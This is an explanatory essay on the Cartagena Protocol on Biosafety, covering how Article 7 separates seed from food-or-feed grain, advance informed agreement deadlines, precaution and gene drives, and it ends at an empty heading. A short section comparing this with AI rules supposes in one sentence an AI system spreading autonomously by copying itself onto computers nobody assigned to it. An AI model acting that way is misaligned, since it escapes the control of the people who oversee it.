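# The Cartagena Protocol's separate procedure for modified organisms traded as food, feed or for processing, and its use as a precedent for AI rules

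## The Protocol and its two procedures

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the movement of living, genetically modified organisms between countries. It supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 conservation treaty, and contains two procedures for organisms that a country is about to receive for the first time. The fuller procedure covers organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seed. The lighter one covers bulk commodities intended for food, feed or processing.

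A single maize variety can fall under both procedures. Suppose a seed company has added a gene that makes a variety toxic to a caterpillar pest, and the variety is going to a country that has never received it. One shipment is seed for farmers to sow. Another is several thousand tonnes of grain of the same variety, for a mill that makes animal feed. Both contain the added gene, and many of the kernels in the grain shipment would sprout if planted. Before the seed leaves, the exporter or its government must notify the importing country's government, which assesses the risk and decides whether to let the seed in. The treaty requires no such notice for the grain, though the importing country may require it under its own law.

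### What counts as a living modified organism

The treaty's term for such maize is "living modified organism", or LMO. In everyday usage, this means the same as "genetically modified organism", according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Cartagena Protocol*, a page on the treaty's online register, although definitions of the more familiar term vary widely. Article 3 of the treaty defines an LMO as a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology (CBD Secretariat, *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000).

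Under the Protocol, "living" covers any biological entity "capable of transferring or replicating genetic material", expressly including sterile organisms, viruses and viroids (tiny loops of RNA that infect plants). A viable maize kernel qualifies, even on its way to a mill, because its embryo copies its DNA every time a cell divides. Refined maize oil does not qualify, because pressing and refining leave nothing in it that could copy itself or pass on a gene. The same is true of cornstarch and fuel ethanol, which the Biosafety Clearing-House lists among the processed products of LMOs.

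The negotiators argued at length about whether the Protocol should cover such goods. Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues report in *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003) that the drafts called them "products thereof" and that the final text generally leaves them out. Only a few provisions on risk assessment cover them, and only if they still contain detectable modified genetic material that can replicate. The Protocol therefore applies to a cargo of whole, living modified maize kernels, but almost none of it applies once the kernels are ground into flour.

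"Modern biotechnology" means either laboratory techniques that work directly on DNA or RNA outside the organism, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. In both cases the technique must overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and it must not be one that breeders traditionally use. Mackenzie and colleagues, whose guide is not binding but draws on the recollections of people who negotiated the text, read this as a test of how an organism is made, so an organism made with these techniques is an LMO even if the same genetic make-up could have arisen in nature. A change to a single nucleotide, one "letter" of the genetic code, can be enough. If a breeder crosses an LMO with an ordinary plant by traditional means, any offspring that inherit the new combination are LMOs too. The maize in the ship is therefore an LMO, even though it grew in a farmer's field,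 a generation away from anything the seed company handled.

### Aim, dates and membership

The Protocol's aim, set out in Article 1, is to contribute to an adequate level of protection when people transfer, handle and use LMOs that may harm biological diversity or hinder its conservation and sustainable use, "taking also into account risks to human health". Ecological harms come before health risks because the parent treaty is about conservation. For instance, a modified crop may pass its new gene to a wild relative, which then becomes a more invasive weed, or a plant toxic to a pest may also kill useful insects. Article 1 also refers to the precautionary approach of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

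Governments planned to finish the Protocol in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but failed to agree. They adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000 and kept Cartagena's name. It entered into force on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. States that have joined are called Parties, as is the European Union, which joined in its own right. The CBD Secretariat's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026), dated 6 July, lists 173 Parties. The most recent to join was Sierra Leone, in 2020. The Parties still meet and take decisions under the treaty. Their session in Yerevan in October 2026 covered the risk assessment of LMOs, among other subjects, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

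The Protocol has 173 Parties, but five large grain exporters are not among them. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* also lists the countries that have not joined. Argentina and Canada signed but never ratified, while Australia, Russia and the United States did not sign. The United States could not join today, because only Parties to the parent Convention may do so and it has never ratified that Convention.

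The absence of major growers from the Protocol mattered most at the start. In 2001, according to figures that Mackenzie and colleagues cite, the United States, Argentina and Canada had 96% of the world's area of modified crops, so nearly all the trade that the negotiators had argued over came from countries that the treaty would not bind. But Brazil, now among the largest growers of modified crops, has been a Party since 2004, and Paraguay, Uruguay and Ukraine are also Parties.

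Most of the Protocol's detailed duties apply to movements from one Party to another. If the seed company in the maize example ships from the United States, which is not a Party, the US government has no duty under the treaty to ensure that anyone notifies the importing country. Article 24 requires only that trade between Parties and non-Parties be "consistent with the objective" of the Protocol, so the importing country must rely largely on its own import law.

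The Parties exchange information through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online register that Article 20 created. Governments use it to publish their biosafety laws, summaries of their risk assessments, and their final decisions on importing or releasing LMOs.

### How Article 7 separates seed from grain

Article 7 of the Protocol determines which procedure applies. Article 7(1) requires the fuller procedure, called advance informed agreement (AIA), before the first deliberate shipment of an LMO "for intentional introduction into the environment" of the importing country. Article 7(2) excludes LMOs "intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing" from that phrase, and Article 7(3) places them under Article 11 instead. Official documents abbreviate them to LMO-FFP, though "commodity LMOs" is easier to read. *An introduction to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2023), a training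 text from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gives a bulk shipment of maize or soybeans that nobody intends to use as seed as the typical case.

Paragraph 2 is a stipulation and does not rest on any finding that grain cannot grow. Mackenzie and colleagues are explicit that such grain meets the legal definition of an LMO. A kernel that falls off a lorry and sprouts beside the road is in the environment in the ordinary sense, but declaring the cargo as feed has already settled which procedure applies. The legal difference between the two shipments of maize is their intended use.

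Under AIA, the exporting side notifies the importing country in writing before the first shipment, and the importing country bases its decision on a risk assessment. It has 270 days from receiving the notification to answer, unless it extends the period or asks for more information. Failure to answer does not count as consent.

The Article 11 procedure starts when a Party approves for domestic use an LMO that may later be traded as a commodity. That Party must inform all the other Parties through the Biosafety Clearing-House within fifteen days. Each importing country then decides under its own law whether and how to control its import. UNEP contrasts the two procedures by calling AIA bilateral and the Article 11 procedure a multilateral exchange of information. Article 11 does not require the grain trader in the example to write to the government of the feed mill's country. Mackenzie and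 colleagues call this procedure "less onerous" and describe it as the settlement of a dispute that had put the whole treaty at risk.

The Protocol covers commodity LMOs. Under Article 4, it applies to the movement, transit, handling and use of all LMOs that may have adverse effects on biological diversity. AIA applies to a much smaller group of LMOs.

| What crosses the border | Does the Protocol cover it? | Does AIA apply to the first import? |
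|---|---|---|
| Modified maize seed for sowing | Yes | Yes (Article 7(1)) |
| Modified maize grain for food, feed or processing | Yes | No; the Article 11 procedure applies |
| Modified seed for a closed facility that meets the importing country's standards | Yes | No (Article 6(2)) |
| Modified maize passing through a third country | Yes | Not for the country of transit (Article 6(1)) |
| A live modified vaccine for people that another international agreement or body deals with | In part; the rules on cross-border movement do not apply (Article 5) | No |
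| Refined oil from modified maize | No, apart from some provisions on risk assessment | No |

According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the Protocol's two scopes made agreement possible, an arrangement their guide calls "innovative mathematics". Governments that wanted a broad treaty could point to Article 4 and claim that it covered every LMO, while those that wanted a narrow one could be reassured by the exceptions.

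Because of the wider scope, each Party must ensure that the grain is handled, packed and transported safely. If a release is likely to carry an LMO across a border and do significant harm there, the government concerned must warn the affected countries. Under Article 18(2), the grain's shipping papers must state that it "may contain" LMOs and that these are not intended for introduction into the environment. The papers for the seed must also identify the organism, its relevant traits and any requirements for handling it safely. An importing country may still require its own risk assessment and consent before any modified grain comes in, though the treaty does not oblige it to.

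### Why the split might interest people who write AI rules

A trained AI model, like the maize variety, can reach the world by more than one route. In mass-market deployment, a company usually offers the model to the general public as a service that runs on the company's own computers. In open-weight release, the company publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can copy, run and change the model. The parameters may be identical in both cases, but the company keeps less control over an open-weight model. An AI system could also spread autonomously, by copying itself to computers that no responsible person has assigned to it and continuing to run there.

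A single demanding procedure for every product would heavily burden ordinary uses, while a single light one would be too weak for irreversible releases. Two procedures seem the obvious solution, but rule-makers must then decide which products go through which. Article 7 shows one way to do this, an intended-use trigger, which sets duties by what a product is meant for rather than what it can do.

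Many other laws also use triggers based on intended use. Unlike most of the products those laws govern, such as medicines or cars, LMOs can multiply after they are sold, so the effects of a mistake about intended use can spread beyond the original sale. The governments that wrote the Protocol knew this and still classified LMOs by intended use. Their rule has been in force since 2003 and has applied to many kernels that were bought as feed but could still grow.

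## What counts as intentional introduction into the environment

The Protocol does not define "intentional introduction into the environment", the condition that triggers advance informed agreement (AIA). It excludes commodity LMOs, but governments have to decide for themselves what else counts, from field trials to cut carnations.

Some examples of intentional introduction are undisputed. Mackenzie and colleagues list field trials, the commercial growing of modified crops, and the deliberate release of transgenic fish or modified microbes. In a decision at their ninth meeting, in 2018, the Parties added that an introduction may be experimental or commercial.

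The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's record of the negotiations, *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, traces the phrase to a late stage of drafting, the Cartagena meeting of February 1999. Veit Koester, who chaired the working group, first proposed advance informed agreement for living modified organisms "destined for growth, reproduction and propagation in the environment". A revision of his draft replaced this with "intentional introduction into the environment" and added the exclusion for commodities. The change shifted the focus from what the organism would do to what a person does with it. The old wording would arguably have missed the release of a sterile mosquito, for example, because the mosquito is not destined to reproduce. But both wordings depend on somebody's plan for the organism, not on what it is able to do, so feed grain is not "destined" for growth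 even if it could grow.

### Introduction and contained use

The Protocol does define contained use. Under Article 3(b), it takes place inside a facility or other physical structure, with specific measures that effectively limit the organisms' contact with the outside environment and their effect on it. Contained use is exempt from AIA only if it also meets the importing country's standards. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Transit and Contained Use of Living Modified Organisms* (2018) summarises the measures governments require in practice, which an inspector can check: fully enclosed rooms with an anteroom, insect mesh, bags over flowers to catch pollen, and plants that cannot flower.

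Modified grain at a feed mill is not contained, but it does not legally count as intentionally introduced into the environment. Article 7(2) exempts it because of its intended use and sets no physical conditions, so the mill needs no containment measures.

Governments have disagreed about whether field trials count as contained use or as intentional introduction. The Protocol's Compliance Committee, which reviews whether Parties meet their obligations, examined 30 decisions that seven Parties had registered as contained use. It found that some of them concerned introductions into the environment; the Party concerned had already relabelled ten. The Committee then proposed that any field trial, even a confined one, should count as an intentional introduction. The Parties adopted a weaker version, under which a trial counts as an introduction if it does not meet the conditions in Article 3(b).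 A government can therefore treat a trial inside a sealed greenhouse as contained use. It might try the same argument for an open plot, since one of the containment measures that governments listed was a distance of at least 300 metres from compatible crops. That argument should fail, because a margin of bare land is not the physical structure that Article 3(b) requires.

National laws tend to use the word "release", but their definitions differ. Mackenzie and colleagues quote several as they stood in 2003. The EU's Directive 2001/18 defines deliberate release as an intentional introduction without specific containment measures to limit the organism's contact with people and the environment. Under Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, any intentional release into the open environment qualifies, even if steps are taken to limit the organism's spread or persistence. A fenced and guarded trial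 plot is therefore a release in Australia, while its status under the EU definition depends on whether the precautions amount to containment.

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 has the widest definition of these. It defines deliberate release as any production or use that is not contained use. The Act's examples include importing, transporting and marketing modified organisms, disposing of waste that contains live ones, and keeping them in a greenhouse or fish farm without the necessary approval. A cargo of modified feed maize is therefore a deliberate release in Norway from the moment of import, whatever anyone plans to do with the grain, while the Protocol does not count it as an introduction.

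### Whose intention counts

Applying the Protocol requires determining someone's intention, but Article 7 does not specify whose. Mackenzie and colleagues name three candidates: the exporter, the importer and the importing country. The AIA procedure points to the exporter, because the exporting side starts it by sending the notification. If nobody on that side regards the shipment as meant for release, they will not send one. But Mackenzie and colleagues also observe that the exporter is unlikely to have any part in the organism's final use.

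Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003), which implements the Protocol, the exporter is normally the person who holds the contract with the foreign recipient and has the power to send the goods out of the Union. The exporter states the intended use in the notification or, for commodities, declares in the shipping documents that the organisms are for food, feed or processing and not for deliberate release. Member states must have penalties for breaches of the regulation, so an exporter who makes a false declaration risks being penalised.

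The importer's intention would often be a better guide to how a shipment will be used. A trader who buys maize for a mill, or plans to sell part of it as seed, knows more about where it will go than the shipper does. But the importer does not send the notification, so a plan that the importer does not disclose will not trigger one.

An importing government that knows farmers commonly plant grain from the market could also decide for itself that whole grain is imported partly for sowing. Article 7 does not expressly forbid this reading, but it would undo much of the exclusion in Article 7(2). A government worried about planting has a simpler remedy in its own import law.

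Someone other than these three may decide whether a kernel grows. A smallholder might buy a sack of imported maize at a market, eat most of it and sow the rest. The smallholder had no intention about that grain when the ship sailed. The exporter's declaration was true when made, and the later sowing does not make it false.

### Conventional seed with modified traces

The word "intentional" appears twice in Article 7(1), which covers the first "intentional transboundary movement" of LMOs for "intentional introduction into the environment". Mackenzie and colleagues describe a case in which the meaning of "intentional" movement is unclear. An exporter sends conventional seed abroad, knowing or suspecting that it contains a small percentage of LMOs. AIA seems to apply if the exporter only has to intend to move the consignment, but it does not apply if the exporter has to intend to move LMOs.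 Mackenzie and colleagues leave the question open.

The phrase "intentional introduction into the environment" raises the same difficulty, since the farmer who buys the seed means to sow it but does not mean to release an LMO. Ecologically, though, this shipment is far more like modified seed than feed, because all of it will be sown.

Both readings have drawbacks. Many legal systems treat people as intending a result they know is practically certain. On that approach, an exporter who has measured the contamination intends to ship LMOs, but one who only suspects contamination may not intend to. This gives seed companies a reason not to test. Applying "intentional" to the movement alone removes that incentive, but then a single stray seed could trigger AIA for a whole consignment. Regulators would need a threshold below which traces do not count, and Article 7 does not contain one.

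### What "direct" use excludes

Mackenzie and colleagues infer from the word "direct" that the commodity procedure applies only if the LMO has no intermediate use in the importing country. People eat the crop from seed potatoes, for example, only after a farmer has planted the potatoes and they have multiplied. Planting is an intermediate use, so AIA applies. Without the word "direct", the owner of almost any crop seed could argue that it was ultimately for food.

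The word "direct" in Article 7(2) excludes organisms that will be grown first, but it does not require anyone to keep the organism indoors. A farmer who scatters whole modified maize for hens in a yard is deliberately putting living seeds on open ground. In ordinary language this might well be an intentional introduction, but Article 7(2) keeps it outside the advance informed agreement (AIA) procedure because the maize is used directly as feed.

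"Processing" is harder to interpret. It plainly covers maize that a factory will turn into starch. Mackenzie and colleagues think it may also cover LMOs used in industrial processes to make plastics or oils, and the Biosafety Clearing-House's *LMOs intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing* repeats this example. These LMOs could be crops that serve as raw material or microbes that carry out the conversion. The interpretation hardly matters for microbes in a sealed vat, since they can be exempt from AIA as contained use. But a broad reading of "processing" would also exempt modified algae growing and reproducing in an open outdoor pond. Treating the pond as an intermediate use would fit the purpose of Article 7 better.

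### No duty to confirm the end use

A rule based on intended use would be more reliable if somebody had to check the actual use. The Protocol does not expressly require the exporter or the exporting country to seek confirmation that buyers will use an LMO only as intended. Mackenzie and colleagues contrast this with the Basel Convention, the 1989 treaty on the movement and disposal of hazardous waste. Basel's provisions aim to ensure that arrangements for managing waste in an environmentally sound way are in place in the receiving country before the waste crosses a border.

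The negotiators knew this model, since AIA loosely follows the consent procedures of Basel and of the Rotterdam Convention on trade in chemicals. Mackenzie and colleagues give no reason for the omission. The nature of the trade is probably part of the reason. Hazardous waste usually goes to an identified site, whereas grain merchants mix, split and resell their cargoes, so an exporter could hardly vouch for all of the grain. Opponents of extending AIA to commodities argued that even requiring a notification and a decision before the first shipment could prove unworkable.

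That explanation is less convincing for contained use, where the recipient is often a single named laboratory. The exporter again does not have to ensure that the organism stays contained or that the importing country's containment standards are adequate. In the final negotiations, some governments expressed serious concern about these provisions. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that an importing country may be justified in requiring AIA from the start if somebody may later release the organism.

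They also raise the possibility that Article 2(2) implies a duty to check end use. It obliges Parties to ensure that people handle and use LMOs in ways that prevent or reduce risks to biological diversity, and this arguably binds exporting countries as well as importing ones. The article is a weak basis for such a duty because it binds governments, not traders, and does not specify what a government must do. For commodities, the EU regulation requires a written declaration from the exporter but no inquiry into what happened to them after delivery.

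### Hard cases

In the table below, "settled" means the words of Article 7 determine the answer for the shipment as described. "Inference" means the answer rests on the ordinary meaning of the words or on non-binding guidance, so a government could reasonably disagree.

| Shipment | Likely procedure | Settled or inference? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maize grain sold as food, some of which a buyer later sows | Article 11 | Settled for grain intended as food; inference that later sowing changes nothing | Does it matter if the importer expects some buyers to sow it? |
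| Cassava for eating | Article 11 | Settled | Little |
| Cassava for planting | AIA | Settled | Little; people will eat the crop, but planting comes first |
| Live fish sold for eating | Article 11 | Inference | Is fattening the fish in a pond an intermediate use? |
| Cut flowers | Probably neither | Inference | Does an LMO count as introduced if it is neither a commodity nor contained? |
| Microbes for industrial processing | Article 11, or the exemption for contained use | Inference | Does "processing" cover organisms that do the work, and what if the tank is open? |
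| Mosquitoes for release | AIA | Inference, but a strong one | What if their eggs go to a laboratory first? |

The Biosafety Clearing-House uses cassava to show that one organism can fall under both procedures. Growers plant cassava from stem cuttings, while people eat the roots, so a customs officer can see which use the sender intends. This is harder with maize, because a kernel meant for milling may look the same as one meant for planting.

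Modified cut flowers probably fall under neither of the Protocol's two procedures. They are not for food, feed or processing, so Article 7(2) does not exempt them. On the Norwegian approach they would count as released, because a home is not a containment facility. But the Protocol refers to "intentional" introduction, and a florist does not intend to introduce anything into the environment. The EU's rules on shipping documents suggest that its legislators expected some organisms to fall outside both procedures. The rules require the same detailed papers for "any other GMO" as for organisms meant for release, although the duty to notify the importing country covers only organisms meant for release.

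The classification of live fish depends largely on how long they stay alive. A fish that goes from a tank to a kitchen within days is used directly as food. One that grows in a pond for months seems more like the seed potato, and the case for AIA is even stronger if it breeds there. If a buyer sets a fish free, the exporter's classification still stands, as it does for the smallholder with the sack of maize.

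Releasing mosquitoes is an introduction in the ordinary sense, and is similar to releasing the transgenic fish and microbes that Mackenzie and colleagues list. It is less clear whether AIA applies when a developer sends eggs to a closed insectary, rears them there and releases the adults. If only the first destination counts, the shipment is for contained use and AIA does not apply, even if the insects carry a gene drive, a genetic element that biases inheritance so that it can spread through a wild population. Article 6(2), which exempts contained use, lacks the word "direct" that limits the exemption for food, so its text does not clearly exclude this route. But it would be odd to call insects "destined for contained use" when everyone involved plans to release them.

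### What an intended-use trigger can track

A government can apply an intended-use trigger from a document before a shipment leaves, without testing the organism or following the cargo. This is the trigger's main practical advantage. The intended use is also decent evidence of exposure, since a seed merchant's customers will plant nearly all of the seed, while a mill will grind nearly all of its grain. Sometimes the intended use even determines the physical form of the goods, as with cassava, and then the trigger is almost as dependable as an inspection.

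A trigger based on intent is least dependable when the same goods can be consumed or planted. A maize kernel is the same whatever its owner plans to do with it, and it may have several owners between the port and the field. The trigger also does not cover accidents such as roadside spills, because nobody intends them. How often imported grain escapes this way is an empirical question.

According to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the negotiators considered a draft that referred to a change in an LMO's intended use when dealing with risk assessment for later imports. The final Article 12 instead lets the importing country decide whether to require an assessment for later imports. But Article 12 is part of the AIA procedure, so it does not apply to grain that entered as a commodity, and no provision of Article 7 moves such grain into that procedure once somebody decides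 to plant it.

A sown maize kernel can produce an ear with several hundred more kernels, for which no exporter has declared a purpose. Article 7 applies to shipments between countries, so it does not cover plants that grow inside the importing country.

A treaty could instead tie the trigger more closely to whether the organism can reproduce. It could require AIA for all viable grain, or exempt grain only if it travels in sealed containers to an approved mill. Traders can already avoid the question of intended use by grinding maize before export, since flour cannot grow regardless of what the buyer plans to do with it.

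## Advance informed agreement for organisms meant for release

Suppose the company with the caterpillar-resistant maize wants to sell seed in a country that has never received the variety. The exporting and importing countries are both Parties, so advance informed agreement (AIA) applies. The importing country's biosafety authority receives the notification on 1 June 2027.

### Notification and acknowledgement

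Article 8 requires the Party of export to notify the importing country in writing or to require the exporter to do so. In either case, the exporting country must legally require exporters to give accurate information, so a company that misdescribes its maize should face consequences at home as well as abroad.

Annex I lists the minimum contents of the notification. Some are routine, such as names, quantities and planned dates. Others are biological, such as the plant that received the new gene, the organism that supplied it, the technique used and the resulting traits. The exporter must also describe habitats where the organism could persist and, if known, identify the crop's centres of origin. Maize, for example, originated in Mexico, where wild relatives grow beside the crop and could pick up the gene. The notification must also include how the exporting country regulates the organism,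 with the reasons for any ban, the result of any notification to other governments, and an existing risk assessment report.

The notifier may ask the authority to keep some of this confidential. According to UNEP, four items can never be confidential: the notifier's name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and emergency response plans. If the two sides disagree about anything else, the authority must consult the notifier before disclosing it, and the notifier may withdraw the application.

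The authority has ninety days, until 30 August 2027 in the example, to acknowledge the notification in writing. Under Article 9, it must give the date of receipt and say whether the file looks complete. It must also say whether it will follow its own national procedure, which must be consistent with the Protocol, or the one in Article 10. By the same date, the authority must tell the notifier whether the seed may be shipped only after written consent or after at least ninety days without it.

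The Protocol does not specify whether an incomplete notification starts the time limit for the final decision. An authority that finds information missing does best to request it formally, because days spent waiting for it do not count toward that limit.

### Who assesses the risk, and who pays

The importing country must ensure that a risk assessment is done before it decides, but Article 15 lets it require the exporter to do the assessment and the notifier to pay for it. An exporting government that sends the notification itself is the notifier and may have to pay, so it has a good reason to leave notification to the exporter.

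Exporters usually have the best data on their own product, and a small authority may have no laboratory to repeat the trials. But an exporter that carries out the assessment is also the party that most wants approval. The importing government remains responsible for the decision, so it needs at least enough expertise to notice a missing experiment.

Under Annex III, the assessor first identifies new characteristics of the maize that could do harm, here a toxin in the leaves and perhaps the pollen. The assessor then estimates how likely the harm is, given how the country's farmers would grow the crop, and how serious it would be. The assessor combines the two estimates into an overall risk and recommends whether the country can accept it or manage it, for example by planting strips of ordinary maize to slow the evolution of resistant pests. If the level of risk remains uncertain, the assessor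 can ask for more information, propose precautions or have the crop monitored after planting.

Throughout, the assessment compares the modified plant with the unmodified plant in the same environment. Ordinary maize fields also harm wildlife, so the assessment covers only what the new gene adds. Mackenzie and colleagues separate direct from indirect effects and immediate from delayed ones. The death of a harmless butterfly's caterpillars from the toxin would be a direct effect, and a resulting decline in the birds that eat them would be indirect. Resistance in the pest would be delayed, possibly by many seasons, so a one-year field trial could miss it.

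The rule on costs in Article 15 covers only the assessment. If somebody ships the seed illegally, the affected country may ask the Party of origin under Article 25 to take it back or destroy it at that Party's expense. A separate treaty, the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010, covers damage to biodiversity. Its parties must require the operator, meaning whoever controls the organism, to respond to the damage. If their authorities have to respond instead, they may recover the cost from the operator.

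### The decision and its deadline

The authority must respond within 270 days of receiving the notification, which in this example means by 26 February 2028. Acknowledging the notification does not restart the count. The table shows the same example with a request for information and an extension added.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The authority receives the notification | The 270 days begin |
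| 30 August 2027 | Last day for the authority to acknowledge receipt | None |
| 15 October 2027 | The authority asks the company for data on local butterflies | The clock stops after 136 days |
| 14 December 2027 | The company supplies the data | The clock restarts; the 60 days of waiting do not count |
| 26 February 2028 | Original deadline | No longer applies because of the pause |
| 26 April 2028 | New deadline | The authority extends it by 120 days |
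| 24 August 2028 | Deadline after the extension | The authority must respond |

Under Article 10(3), the authority can approve the import (with or without conditions), prohibit it, request more information, or extend the period by a defined length of time. Only approval and prohibition decide whether the import can go ahead. An authority can therefore meet its deadline by announcing that it needs longer, and the Protocol sets no maximum for an extension. The authority must give reasons for every response except unconditional approval, and it must send the response to both the notifier and the Biosafety Clearing-House.

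Such delays can reduce a company's sales. Farmers in much of the northern hemisphere sow maize in April and May, so a company might have time to deliver its seed if approval came in February, but would probably lose a year's sales if it came in late April.

Article 26 also allows the authority to consider the socio-economic effects of the organism's impact on biodiversity, especially the value of that biodiversity to indigenous and local communities. This would apply, for example, to seed that might cross with traditional maize varieties. UNEP says governments are to consult the public about such decisions, in accordance with their own laws.

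### When the importing country does not answer

Silence does not count as consent under Article 9(4), which covers a missing acknowledgement, or Article 10(5), which covers a missing decision. Article 11(7) has similar wording for commodities. If the authority in the example never replies, the importing country has broken its obligation to answer, but the company still gains no right to ship its seed from 27 February 2028.

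In one apparent exception, an authority can tell the notifier, when acknowledging the notification, that the shipment may proceed without further written consent after at least ninety days. Silence then has the effect of approval, but only because the government chose this in writing beforehand.

This rule protects countries whose authorities have too few staff to assess an application in time. If approval were automatic after the deadline, an exporter could gain access to a country because its officials were overworked. But the rule also lets a government keep a product out indefinitely by doing nothing, without giving the reasons that a formal refusal would require. The drafters' choice still seems better for an organism that is hard to remove once planted, because a mistaken approval may leave the gene in the country's fields or wild plants, whereas a late one means lost sales for the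 exporter.

### The precaution clause

Under Article 10(6), if a government has carried out an assessment and still does not know how much harm to expect, that lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent" it from taking a decision to avoid or minimise the potential harm. The government could refuse the maize because nobody has studied its effect on a local butterfly, or approve the seed only for regions where the butterfly does not live.

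The clause allows a government to be cautious but does not require it, so another government could approve the same seed on the same evidence. An assessment is still needed, because decisions under Article 10 must comply with Article 15. Under Annex III, a lack of scientific knowledge does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. An exporter therefore cannot present missing evidence of harm as proof of safety, nor should a government present it as proof of danger.

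Article 10(6) goes further than the Rio Declaration in one respect, because it refers only to "potential adverse effects" rather than serious or irreversible damage. It is also looser than the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. That agreement lets governments act provisionally on insufficient evidence but requires them to seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. A precautionary refusal under Article 10(6) has no expiry date, and exporters who object have to ask for a review.

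### Why only the first shipment counts

AIA applies only to the first shipment because the assessment covers the organism and the place where it will be released, and a second shipment of the same seed raises the same biological questions. Article 10(3) therefore requires the authority to specify how an approval will apply to later imports.

AIA borrows the idea of prior informed consent from treaties that handle repeat shipments in different ways. The Basel Convention requires consent for each movement of hazardous waste because loads can differ in composition and destination, although one consent may cover a series of similar shipments for up to a year. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a government's decision on a listed chemical covers future imports. AIA is closer to the Rotterdam approach, but its decisions start from an individual notification and there is no common list of organisms.

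The duty to notify covers only the first shipment, which might be a few kilograms of seed for a field trial. Article 7 would not by itself require another notification for the commercial shipments that followed. An authority can prevent this by approving only the trial and requiring a new application for anything larger.

Article 12 allows the importing country to change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information about harm. It must then explain the change to earlier notifiers and the Biosafety Clearing-House within thirty days. The exporting side can also ask for a review if circumstances have changed or there is new evidence, and the importing country must reply within ninety days. Review works fairly well for maize seed that farmers buy each year. If the maize's toxin turns out to kill a local butterfly, the government can stop the next delivery, and most of the maize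 will be gone from the fields after harvest.

### Exemptions from the procedure

Three provisions let countries skip some or all of the procedure even for organisms meant for release. Under Article 7(4), the Parties can together identify organisms that are unlikely to harm biodiversity, taking human health into account, and AIA then no longer applies to those organisms anywhere. In practice the Parties decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block this.

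A country can also relax the rules for its own imports under Article 13. It may let certain shipments begin as soon as it is notified of them, or exempt certain organisms from AIA. It must announce this in advance through the Biosafety Clearing-House and have adequate safety measures in place. A government might sensibly do this for a variety that its own farmers already grow.

Article 14 allows groups of countries to replace the Protocol's procedure with their own agreement, as long as it provides at least as much protection as the Protocol. A regional body could, for example, assess maize seed once for all its members. Article 14(4) also lets any Party apply its domestic regulations to specific imports if it notifies the Biosafety Clearing-House.

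Under Article 13 a country can waive the procedure without asking its neighbours. That is reasonable if the organism will mostly stay where people plant it.

### Gene drives and the consent of neighbours

An animal that carries a normal gene on one of two paired chromosomes passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. In a common design, the drive cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. If the copying succeeds in a proportion *c* of cases, the drive passes to (1 + *c*)/2 of the offspring. At a 95% success rate, 97.5% of offspring inherit the drive.

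The effect compounds over generations. Let *q* be the drive's share of all copies of that gene in a large population. If mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share in the next generation is *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*). Starting from 1%, with *c* at 0.95, the share passes 97% after nine generations. With *c* at zero, as for an ordinary added gene, it would stay at 1%. Spread is less predictable in real populations, because resistance can evolve, carriers may be weaker and animals do not mix evenly. Still, a small release of such an organism could change a whole population, as some designs are meant to do.

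A country might import gene-drive mosquitoes to fight malaria when the same species breeds on both sides of its border. AIA requires the importing country's consent but not its neighbour's, although the mosquitoes may soon cross the border. If scientists developed the insects in the country of release, there is no import and AIA does not apply.

The neighbour's main protection is Article 17, which requires governments to warn and consult affected countries about unintentional movements across borders, but only if significant harm is likely. A government that has just approved the mosquitoes after a favourable risk assessment will probably conclude that such harm is not likely. Even where Article 17 applies, it gives the neighbour no right to refuse the mosquitoes.

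It is also doubtful that such a crossing counts as unintentional. The working definition of unintentional movement that the Parties adopted in 2016 covers organisms that have "inadvertently" crossed a border. That fits a mosquito that escapes from a trial better than one whose developers expect it to spread through the region. The neighbour could argue that it was entitled to its own notification because planned spread is an intentional movement. But the notification rules in Article 8 are written for exporters and shipments, and neither is involved when a mosquito flies across a border.

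Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of genetic engineering, argues that self-spreading organisms fundamentally challenge consent procedures and make movement across borders "a near inevitability". It also stresses that nobody can recall a gene drive that goes wrong. The first point is too sweeping for gene drives in general, since some designs should fade out or remain local, but it is hard to dispute for a drive intended to spread without limit. The second point also exposes a weakness in Article 12, because withdrawing approval stops only later shipments, and one shipment may be enough for such a drive to spread.

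An importing government could take its neighbours into account without any change to the treaty. Annex III refers to the "likely potential receiving environment", which for a mosquito that spreads arguably extends across the border. The assessment would then cover foreign ecosystems, but the importing government would still make the decision. A regional agreement under Article 14 could require all the neighbours to consent.

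A drawback of such an agreement is that each member could veto the others' malaria programmes. A country that refused would also be deciding for its neighbours, who would go on living with the mosquitoes and the disease. The case for joint consent is strongest where a gene drive is likely to spread far and nobody has shown how to reverse it, and much weaker for a design that dies out after a few generations.

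### What the Parties have agreed on gene drives

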